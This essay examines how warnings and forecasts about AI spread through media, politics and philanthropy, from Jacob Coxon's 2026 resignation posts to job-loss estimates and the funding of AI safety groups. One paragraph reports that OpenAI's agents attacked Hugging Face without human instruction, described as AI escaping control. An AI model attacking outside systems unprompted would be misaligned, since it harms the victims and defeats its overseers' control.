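On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He added that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded calmer in the press told him in private that they were afraid.

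Many retellings made the accusation broader than it was. Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is done under. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he had not called it fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that racing would force it to cut corners. Its headline still called him a "whistleblower", which usually means somebody who reveals wrongdoing, although Coxon had revealed his colleagues' beliefs and made a prediction of his own.

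Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he had said about their beliefs. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally put the risk above 10% "within the next decade" and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". A few days later, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon much more than he disagreed. It also summarised Hubinger's estimate as more than 10% "this decade", a period roughly half as long as the one Hubinger gave, which runs to about 2036.

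The equity story also changed slightly as it spread. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gave up stock he did not yet own. Fortune (2026) saw this as backing his words with his own money, which is fair, since he could have waited. But he still has a financial interest in the industry, because he holds equity in OpenAI, as he told Axios.

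ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* reports that the first post had nearly 76 million views overnight and more than 115 million the next day. It reached 169 million by 13 September, according to paddo. X counts a view each time the post appears on somebody's screen, so one person can add several views, and many people scroll past without reading. Lichtenberg nevertheless reported the views as "over 100 million accounts", and other writers reported them as the number of people.

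Even so, earlier resignations are a useful comparison, because X counts views the same way for everyone. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in its first two days. Tech Brew (2026) described at least four prominent people publicly leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that week. Coxon was less senior than Leike and said much the same thing but drew about 28 times as many views, so the content of the warning can hardly explain the difference.

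Lichtenberg attributes this to a change in the audience. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned, and by September polls found at least 71% of Americans opposed to having one nearby. He also cites what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein named the "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, then repeat it, so others encounter it more often. The newsletter Obsolete gives more weight to the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human telling them to. Both came before Coxon's post, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects. The Hugging Face attack is more closely connected to what he said, since it was an example of AI systems escaping control, whereas people object to data centres largely because of electricity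 bills.

Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development, so his position didn't come from the resignation. Cruz's remark shows only that he had heard the warning and thought it worth repeating. Coxon himself had asked other researchers to consider whether to carry on with the work. Other people told the public on social media to call their legislators.

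The resignation was also recorded in a database of AI incidents and hazards that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, compiles from news reports. *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary and a notice that the entry is not an official view. Anyone who counts the incidents in the database as evidence of AI's dangers would therefore be including this warning in the total.

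### What is known about who helped him

Coxon planned some of the publicity. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert reports in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Coxon arranged an exclusive with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting his thread. The newspaper's story and the thread appeared on the same day, and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* was also on Joe Rogan's podcast that day. Lambert guesses that Coxon told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to amplify the thread. He calls the episode "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, and he thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far.

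In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, an article on the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) alleges that a public-relations firm was involved, although Coxon had denied having outside help. If so, his denial was misleading. How much the firm mattered would depend on when it started. Somebody with 100 million views needs help with interview requests, and hiring a firm for that is quite different from hiring one to stage a resignation.

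Goertzel (2026) gives a longer history of Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from effective-altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, though Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip". Goertzel concludes that Coxon was already worried about AI when he joined the labs and timed his exit for effect, with his movement's support. He also thinks Coxon's fears are sincere. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and has long opposed this movement.

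If the biography is right, it undermines the popular story of a programmer who became alarmed by what he saw at work, but it is poor evidence of a plan. A student who worried about AI in 2022 might apply for a scholarship from people with the same worry and later look for a job in the field, without anybody directing him. Effective altruists did publish career advice recommending jobs at the labs, but thousands of people read it. The newspaper exclusive alone shows some coordination, so Obsolete goes too far in dismissing the talk of it as "conspiracy theories". Even a well-planned launch would not explain most of the reach, because advocacy groups had been planning and paying for publicity for years, and their successes drew one or two million views. The publicity also hurt the movement. By November, effective altruists were answering accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism, AFP's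 *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported.

### What newspapers print about AI risk

Studies of large samples of articles indicate that news about AI is not mostly about extinction, though the episodes above might give that impression.

Bruinsma and colleagues wanted to know who leads the AI debate in Sweden, where political parties have traditionally shaped public opinion. They searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, including 74 that were about it. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10, while academics and company staff co-wrote the other four. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist, all Swedish speakers, sorted the articles by whether their main argument concerned a short-term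 risk, a long-term risk or no risk. The long-term category included hypothetical scenarios as well as threats to humanity's existence.

None of the 14 articles by politicians discussed long-term risk. The authors found a growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022, and they conclude that academics, not politicians, were steering the debate. That conclusion is reasonable for the opinion pages, but 14 articles is a very small sample. If one in ten of all politicians' articles on AI dealt with long-term risk, a sample of 14 would still include none about 23% of the time. Politicians can also speak in parliament and at party meetings, whereas a professor who wants to influence policy may have little besides the newspaper. The sample also ends just before the Bletchley summit, so it covers a period when politicians had less reason to take a position.

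Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied news coverage on a much larger scale in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered links to about 1.2 million English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, kept those from national news sites with a known political leaning, and managed to download 42,853 from 27 countries. A language model, GPT-4o, picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised each negative effect, 47,731 in all. They sorted these effects into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal rights, content safety and cognition. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

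In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers compared 31,252 articles from 115 news sites in six countries. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, and left-leaning outlets wrote most about its socioeconomic and environmental effects. A Republican and a Democrat who read their own side's press would therefore tend to see AI as different problems, one for the police and the other for labour or environmental regulators. Earlier British research is less clear. One study found that right-leaning papers stressed economics and geopolitics while left-leaning papers stressed ethics, but a later study of ChatGPT headlines found no strong polarisation.

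Both of these large samples leave out paywalled articles, which include much of the reporting that officials read. They also give a paragraph in a local paper the same weight as a front-page story. GPT-4o agreed fairly well with human readers on which articles described an effect of AI, scoring 0.82 out of 1 on a standard measure in a test of 300 articles. The low ranking of existential risk is still believable, because these errors would have to be very lopsided to hide widespread coverage of extinction. The ranking only describes coverage up to late 2024, well before Coxon.

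### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, Timnit Gebru and other critics responded to the pause letter by arguing that warnings about existential risk distract from the immediate harms of AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025.

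Three online survey experiments, with hypotheses and analyses registered beforehand, included 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described present effects such as bias and misinformation, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks. If people had only a fixed amount of concern, those who read about catastrophe should have worried less about bias and misinformation than the others did.

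The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, this is stronger evidence than any count of newspaper articles on whether reading about extinction makes individuals care less about discrimination.

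Gebru and other critics also make a claim about institutions, which these experiments don't test. A person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a committee can hold only a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Headlines in a survey also give people little exposure compared with months of coverage. Existential risk ranked low in Allaham and colleagues' 27-country sample, which suggests that it had not crowded other harms out of the press by 2024, but the sample doesn't show whether the same is true of hearings and grants.

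### Who pays for journalism about AI

Newsrooms have been losing staff for two decades, and few have reporters who can judge a technical claim. A Canadian study cited by Bruinsma and colleagues found that journalists were in a weak position relative to AI experts and reluctant to cover controversies about the technology. Philanthropists fund some AI reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, trains journalists and pays them a stipend while they work at established newsrooms such as *TIME* and NBC News. It also makes grants for reporting and publishes *Transformer*. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the three statements compared above.

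On 17 September 2026, nine days after Coxon's resignation, the conservative *Washington Examiner* published an investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which argued that allies of Anthropic back organisations warning about AI. The word "allies" has a factual basis, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and his foundation is the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. But the label suggests that the warnings serve Anthropic, whereas that month's biggest warning accused the company of acting irresponsibly.

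Tarbell answers such criticism by pointing to its editorial policy. Funders have no say in what fellows write, and the host newsroom assigns and edits their work and decides what to publish. This makes it hard for a donor to kill or order a particular story. But the money can still influence coverage, because a donor who pays for reporters on one subject will tend to get more stories on it, however independent the reporters are. The choice of which applicants to train also influences coverage, and editors at the host newsroom don't control that choice.

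AI companies pay news organisations as well, and on a larger scale. OpenAI has licensing agreements with *TIME* and News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* still ran the exclusive on Coxon's resignation, even though OpenAI was one of the two companies he accused. Evidently, a newsroom can take money from an interested party and still publish stories that party would dislike, and this applies to newsrooms with Tarbell fellows too.

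## How consultancies and executives spread forecasts about jobs and growth

Newspapers also print forecasts about work, mostly from economists, consultancies, banks and company executives. Anyone can check these forecasts against employment statistics within a few years, but by then executives may have planned around them and legislators may have quoted them in support of a bill.

### How a forecast can help bring about what it predicts

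*The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) discusses the well-known example of Gordon Moore, who predicted in the 1960s that microchips would keep growing more powerful at a steady exponential rate. Manufacturers believed him and paid for the research needed to keep up, and the prediction held. The sociologist Harro van Lente described this mechanism in 1993: "by sketching a future, others will find reasons to participate".

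Suppose a consultancy forecasts that AI will do half of an insurer's paperwork by 2030. Software companies use the forecast to raise money, and investors start asking insurers about their plans. One insurer announces an AI programme. Its rivals don't know whether the programme will work, but they announce their own because their shareholders are asking why they don't have one. A year later somebody surveys the industry, finds that most insurers plan to automate, and cites this as confirmation of the forecast. But the survey only measures how many insurers responded to the forecast, not how much paperwork AI can do.

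Belief alone isn't enough to make a forecast come true, and Pollock and Williams warn against treating every successful prediction as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore's prediction would have failed if engineers had been unable to make smaller transistors. Pollock and Williams borrow a more careful scheme from Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of finance who studied what happens when traders use an economic theory. Using the theory may have no visible effect or may change the market in some way. In the strongest case the market comes to resemble the theory more closely, but sometimes it comes to resemble it less. Forecasts about jobs could have either of these last two effects. Firms that stop hiring junior accountants because of a forecast help it come true. But if students avoid accountancy because of the same forecast, firms may run short of accountants and have to pay more for them.

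Forecasts can also narrow a debate. Vicsek (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, argues that the dominant expert positions treat technology as the driver of change, present polarised alternatives and obscure uncertainty. A legislator who accepts that AI will eliminate a given number of jobs is likely to discuss how to compensate the workers, and less likely to ask which jobs employers should automate. The Expectations Network, which researchers in this field set up in 2002, observes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to eventual results.

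### What forecasters gain

Some companies sell predictions. Pollock and Williams call such companies "promissory organisations" and studied the largest one in information technology, Gartner, which advises organisations on what software to buy. They found that some of Gartner's predictions mattered much more than others.

Gartner's categories could influence which supplier a buyer chose. An English council asked Gartner about a little-known supplier of customer-management software that it was about to choose. The analysts had never heard of the company, and one wrote that its proposal was probably not in the council's best interests. The supplier replied that Gartner had no category for what it made. A second analyst met the company and was impressed, but by then some of the council's staff had turned against the supplier, and the council dropped it. Gartner's chart ranking suppliers was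 also influential, though suppliers and buyers disputed it and Gartner had to defend it.

Gartner's looser predictions mattered much less, even to the firm itself. At a conference of more than 200 people, an analyst put up his old slides, including a 1996 prediction that distance learning would be mainstream on 80% of campuses by 2001. He asked who thought this had happened, and few hands went up. The audience laughed along with him as he went through other predictions. Pollock and Williams concluded that such failures did little harm to Gartner's reputation.

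Consultancies that publish forecasts about AI and work have incentives similar to those described in research on software purchasing. A free report with a striking number brings press coverage and introduces the firm to executives, who may then pay for advice on how to respond. A report that predicted little change would give them less reason to hire the firm. If the number turns out to be wrong in 15 years, few clients will remember who published it. Consultancies therefore have a motive to publish large numbers, but that doesn't show that any particular number is too large.

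### How 47% "at risk" became 47% lost

The most influential estimate of this kind came from a university. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated how many American jobs computers could in principle take over. They used O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation, to assess 702 occupations covering about 138 million workers.

With a group of machine-learning researchers at an Oxford workshop, they labelled 70 of these occupations by hand, giving a 1 to those whose tasks they thought computers could fully perform and a 0 to the rest. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about. They then described every occupation by nine O\*NET ratings of things computers found difficult, such as manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. An algorithm called a Gaussian process classifier learned how the ratings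 of the 70 occupations related to their labels. From an occupation's ratings it calculated a score, *f*, and turned the score into a probability:

probability of being automatable = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*f*</sup>)

A score of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70%. Frey and Osborne called every occupation at 70% or above "high risk". Those occupations made up 47% of US employment, or about 65 million people.

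To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the other half, repeating this 100 times. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. However, the test compared its answers with the researchers' labels, so a good score doesn't mean the labels were right. In *Behind the headline number* (2019), Coelli and Borland found some of the labels implausible. The workshop had labelled 37 of the 70 occupations automatable, among them accountants and auditors, whose listed tasks include interviewing staff and designing the systems that automate accounts.

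Frey and Osborne wrote explicitly of their 47% figure, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and gave the period only as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". But they also wrote that high-probability occupations were likely to be replaced "relatively soon", so readers who carelessly took the figure as a forecast were not entirely to blame.

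By August 2019 the study had more than 4,100 citations, and researchers had applied its probabilities to Australia, Germany, Japan, South Africa and many other countries. The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines* traces most of the headlines about massive job losses to this study and reports that its predictions led to calls for a universal basic income. Critics misread the number too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wrote in *Oops* (2022) that Frey and Osborne had estimated that technology "would likely" eliminate 47% of US jobs over 20 years, and pointed out that this had not happened.

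Coelli and Borland used a fairer test, asking only whether employment between 2013 and 2018 had grown more slowly in the occupations to which Frey and Osborne gave higher probabilities of automation. Once they accounted for how routine and how manual each occupation was, a standard approach in labour economics, the probabilities did not help explain employment growth. Five years is a short part of "a decade or two", but a useful measure of risk ought to predict at least a little of the change in that time.

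### Why the OECD estimate was so much lower

Three years after the Oxford study, the OECD published *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016), which estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. The paper started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities but applied them to individual workers instead of whole occupations. The lower estimate came from this change in method, not from a more pessimistic view of what the technology could do.

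People with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation, so every one of them counted as high risk. But only 24% of these clerks did neither group work nor face-to-face work, both of which are hard to automate. Retail salespeople had a 92% probability, but only 4% of them did neither. Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which adults reported their own tasks, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and calculated a new probability for each worker. Most workers' probabilities moved from the extremes towards the middle, and only 9% of American workers remained at or above 70%.

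The cut-off at 70% exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. If the estimated risk for every worker in an occupation goes from 72% to 68%, the whole occupation drops out of the high-risk total, though the jobs are hardly any safer. Statistical predictions from incomplete information also tend to cluster in the middle, so the method may have caused some of the fall between the estimates. A later OECD paper covering 32 countries put 14% of jobs at high risk and another 32% in a group it called quite vulnerable, according to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018). A journalist who added the two groups together could report 46%, which is close to Frey and Osborne's figure.

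The task-based approach is more convincing because it uses information about what workers do. But Arntz and colleagues warned readers not to treat their 9% figure as a forecast of lost jobs either. Firms adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates some jobs.

### McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and the Tony Blair Institute

ChatGPT prompted new forecasts in 2023, largely about office workers and professionals. Frey and Osborne had earlier expected low-paid, less educated people to be the most exposed, and scientists and engineers to be fairly safe.

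The management consultancy McKinsey estimated that year that AI and related technologies could automate activities taking up 60–70% of employees' time. This is a share of working time, not of jobs, and in McKinsey's scenarios half of today's work activities would be automated at some point between 2030 and 2060. The investment bank Goldman Sachs wrote that generative AI could "expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation" worldwide. It expected most of the affected jobs to be only partly exposed, with AI helping the workers. It also forecast a 7% rise in global output.

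The Tony Blair Institute, the policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, published estimates of AI's effect on work in Britain in 2024. Its researchers had GPT-4 judge which tasks in the O\*NET database AI could help with, and concluded that AI could save about a fifth of public-sector workers' time. In *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, the institute estimated that AI might eventually displace one to three million private-sector jobs. It expected unemployment to rise by much less, because the losses would be spread over decades and new jobs would appear.

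The Tony Blair Institute's biggest donor is Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, which sells software and cloud computing to governments. Lighthouse Reports and the *New Statesman* reported in 2025 that his foundation had given the institute $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and had since pledged another $218 million. Oracle would benefit if governments followed the institute's advice to adopt AI quickly. The donations helped pay for an organisation that studies how much time AI could save the state, whereas a trade union with the same money might have studied how many public employees would lose their jobs. The donations don't show that anybody adjusted an estimate to please Ellison.

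### How Senate staff used the forecasts

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee used a similar method to estimate how many jobs AI could take. *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) names Ellison among the billionaires investing in AI and estimates that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years, well over half of the total.

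The staff took 15,638 tasks from O\*NET and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rate whether AI or machines could fully automate each one within ten years, partly automate it, automate it with human involvement, or not automate it at all. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplementary ones, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced. Then they added up:

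jobs lost = sum over occupations of (percentage displaced × number of employees)

The weak step in the staff's calculation is converting tasks into job losses. If AI can do 40% of a nurse's tasks, a hospital might employ 40% fewer nurses, or it might have the same nurses spend more time with patients. The calculation assumes the first, so it predicts a loss of 40% of registered nurses. Its only evidence on each task is GPT-4.1's predictions about future technology. GPT-4.1 was presumably trained on many articles about automation, including some about the 47% figure, so its predictions may reflect earlier forecasts.

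The staff explained the method, admitted ChatGPT's limitations and wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen". But the caveats were less prominent in the publicity. The first sentence of the announcement from Senator Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, gave the figure of nearly 100 million jobs without mentioning ChatGPT. Sanders himself described the number as a finding and was "afraid it may be an underestimate", as Common Dreams reported. The headline of Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) also presented it as a finding, though the article called the analysis "ChatGPT-based".

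The staff correctly quoted McKinsey's 60–70% as a potential, but left out its dates. They also wrote that Goldman Sachs had predicted "the worldwide loss" of 300 million jobs, when Goldman had written of jobs that AI could "expose". People had made the same mistake with Frey and Osborne. The staff didn't mention Goldman's forecast of a 7% rise in global output, although their footnote gives the title of Goldman's article, which is about that rise.

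Much of the staff's other evidence consisted of companies' promises to customers and investors. Aurora, which makes driverless-truck systems, had told investors that it could cut customers' driver costs by roughly 24–40%. The staff also cited a World Economic Forum survey in which 40% of corporations planned to reduce their workforce because of AI, and a United Nations forecast that the AI market would grow 25-fold by 2033. These sources are good evidence of what companies want and expect, but weaker evidence of what AI will do, because start-ups looking for investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and the executives who answer surveys read the same forecasts as everyone else.

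Sanders's main remedies can't have originated with the forecasts, because he had supported most of them for years. The staff recommended a 32-hour working week, a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and the repeal of a 1947 labour law. This fits Kingdon's framework, in which people attach solutions they already favour to new problems, in this case AI.

### From Amodei's warning to a Senate bill

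In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He gave the numbers without a model that economists could examine, though he may well know more than they do about what the next systems can do. His warning also implies to investors that Anthropic has an enormous market, so it would be useful to the company even if he sincerely believed it.

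A month later Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, predicted that "literally half of all white-collar jobs", not just entry-level ones, would be lost within a decade. The Senate staff wrote that Farley had "echoed" Amodei, which describes him better than calling him a second source. They reported Amodei's own forecast accurately, attributed it to him and cited the interview in a footnote.

On 5 November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill on AI and jobs. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) reports that they cited Amodei's warning, along with other forecasts, as the impetus. In the announcement from Senator Warner's office (2025), however, Hawley attributed the unemployment figure to unnamed "experts", who "project" that AI could push the rate to 10–20% in the next five years. The announcement does not say that the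 figure was a guess made about five months earlier by the head of an AI company. The Fox News headline then gave only the upper end, 20%, and presented it as the senators' warning.

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, is modest compared with the forecast used to promote it. It would require major companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and the department would publish the results. The Senate referred the bill to the HELP Committee, on which Sanders is the ranking member. A legislator who thought the true figure was 1% would want this data as much as one who believed Amodei's forecast. Repeating the forecast without his name and conditions therefore did less harm here than it would in a bill that budgeted for a specific number of unemployed people.

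The sponsors' own explanation is better evidence of influence than the order of events, but it doesn't show that there would have been no bill without Amodei. Companies were increasingly blaming AI for job cuts by then, and Hawley and Warner had recently worked together on a bill to keep AI chatbots away from children. Politicians also tend to cite the most striking authority available, whoever first gave them the idea.

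If the bill became law, its statistics would depend on how employers explain their decisions. A company that is losing customers may prefer to blame AI for its layoffs, because investors would rather hear about efficiency than falling sales. Another may hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity. If managers had learned from a forecast how to describe their layoffs, the published totals could then appear to confirm that forecast. Economists would at least have regular data that they could compare with payroll records, which they can't do with an interview.

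### What payroll records show about young workers

A fall in office hiring after ChatGPT's release would not by itself show that AI caused it. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies were shrinking after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

Comparing workers with different exposure to AI separates these causes better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford did this with payroll records in August 2025. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed workers, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. This is the best evidence that AI is affecting entry-level jobs in particular, although the exposed occupations include software development, where young people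 might have struggled to find work anyway.

A 13% relative fall for one age group in the most exposed occupations is a much smaller effect than the 10–20% unemployment across the whole economy that Amodei forecast. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so even his lower figure would mean about 17 million out of work. The five-year period in his forecast ends in May 2030.

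## How philanthropic money reaches think tanks and legislative staff

A legislator who hears that AI could push unemployment to 20% will usually ask an aide whether to believe it, and the aide is rarely a specialist. As late as October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI (Irwin, 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign*). Think tanks and fellows paid by outside organizations provide some of the missing expertise, and philanthropists fund many of them.

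### The steps from a donor to a draft bill

Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has no staff. The couple therefore rely on Coefficient Giving, whose employees look for and investigate potential recipients. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator.

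Some philanthropic money goes to think tanks, where researchers write reports and brief officials, and some goes to fellowship programmes, which pay people to work inside government. A fellow in a Senate office does the same work as the other aides. US tax law penalises private foundations that pay for lobbying but lets them pay for research and training, which is one reason the money goes to think tanks and fellowships.

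The donor's direct control weakens along the way. Moskovitz doesn't choose the fellow, and the fellow takes instructions from the senator. But people at each step choose from what the previous step supplied. If a funder mostly supports people who worry about catastrophe, a senator with no opinion about AI can choose freely among the candidates and still end up with an adviser who shares that worry.

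### What the safety funders spend

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the field). The figure rose to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the 2026 total on track to pass $1 billion. In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient employees wrote in a forum post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that they expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus more from dozens of smaller funders.

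Forecasts are part of the reason for the increase. The head of this grantmaking gave two reasons for spending faster. The first was that timelines had shortened, and transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The second was that new donors were expected to enter the field soon, and organisations should grow in time to use the new money. A forecast can therefore increase the budget of the people who study and publicise forecasts, even if it turns out to be wrong.

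Most of the money does not go to people who advise legislators. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three years. Coefficient has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, and now helps decide who gets this money.

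The Future of Life Institute, organiser of the 2023 pause letter, is much smaller but spends a larger share of its money on persuading the public. Its *Finances* puts its 2025 spending at $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million for media and outreach, which was more than it paid its own staff. Its grants were $9.2 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*.

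One donor provided 99% of the Future of Life Institute's revenue, according to the auditors' notes in its *Financial Statements* for 2025. The same notes list $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. That money probably comes from a gift of cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, made in 2021, because the institute describes part of that gift as an endowment. The institute emphasises on its website that it has received more than 1,800 donations from a wide range of donors, which is true of its whole history but misleading about its present income.

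Buterin's gift also shows how little control a donor may have. He expected the institute to get $10–25 million for the tokens, and it got about $500 million. He has since distanced himself from its turn towards political advocacy, as the cryptocurrency exchange BingX reports in *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. His views therefore can't be inferred from the institute's campaigns.

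### The donors' ties to AI companies

Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried funded early work on AI safety and also invested in Anthropic, which gave them a financial interest in the company's growth. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who sits on the Future of Life Institute's board, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million before it collapsed.

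Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI are older. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025).

Moskovitz was an observer on Anthropic's board, so he could attend meetings but not vote. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares, by then worth hundreds of millions of dollars, to a non-profit so they would not profit personally from a sale. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes the *New York Times* report of this, published on the day of Anthropic's stock-market listing that November. The couple's spokesman would not name the non-profit. Bass (2026), a critic of the movement, alleged on X that it is Good Ventures Foundation and that the stake had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. A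 private foundation must list its investments in a public tax return, so others should be able to check the allegation.

If Bass is right about where the shares are, Coefficient's main funder becomes richer when Anthropic does. The transfer ended the couple's personal interest in the company, but the foundation would still have its own. Moskovitz says that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing", which would presumably hurt the share price. This is evidence against the idea that he funds warnings simply to enrich Anthropic, but it does not remove the conflict of interest for a grantee deciding how harshly to criticise the company.

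Grantees handle conflicts of interest differently. METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI accepts money from the large labs. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

These policies will matter more as Anthropic's employees sell their shares. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at about $37.8 billion in February 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion. That September, Semafor's editor, Ben Smith (2026), reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient had given $7 billion to all causes since 2011, less than a fifth of that amount. Its chief executive,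 Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". It may still handle a good deal of Anthropic's employees' money, since it now advises outside donors and is popular with the company's executives.

The companies are also becoming philanthropists themselves. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. In October, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5% of its shares to a fund it owns outright, if stockholders approve. It has ruled out using those shares for lobbying or political giving. Grants to think tanks and fellowship programmes normally count as neither, so the rule still allows the kind of grants through which Open Philanthropy's money reached Washington.

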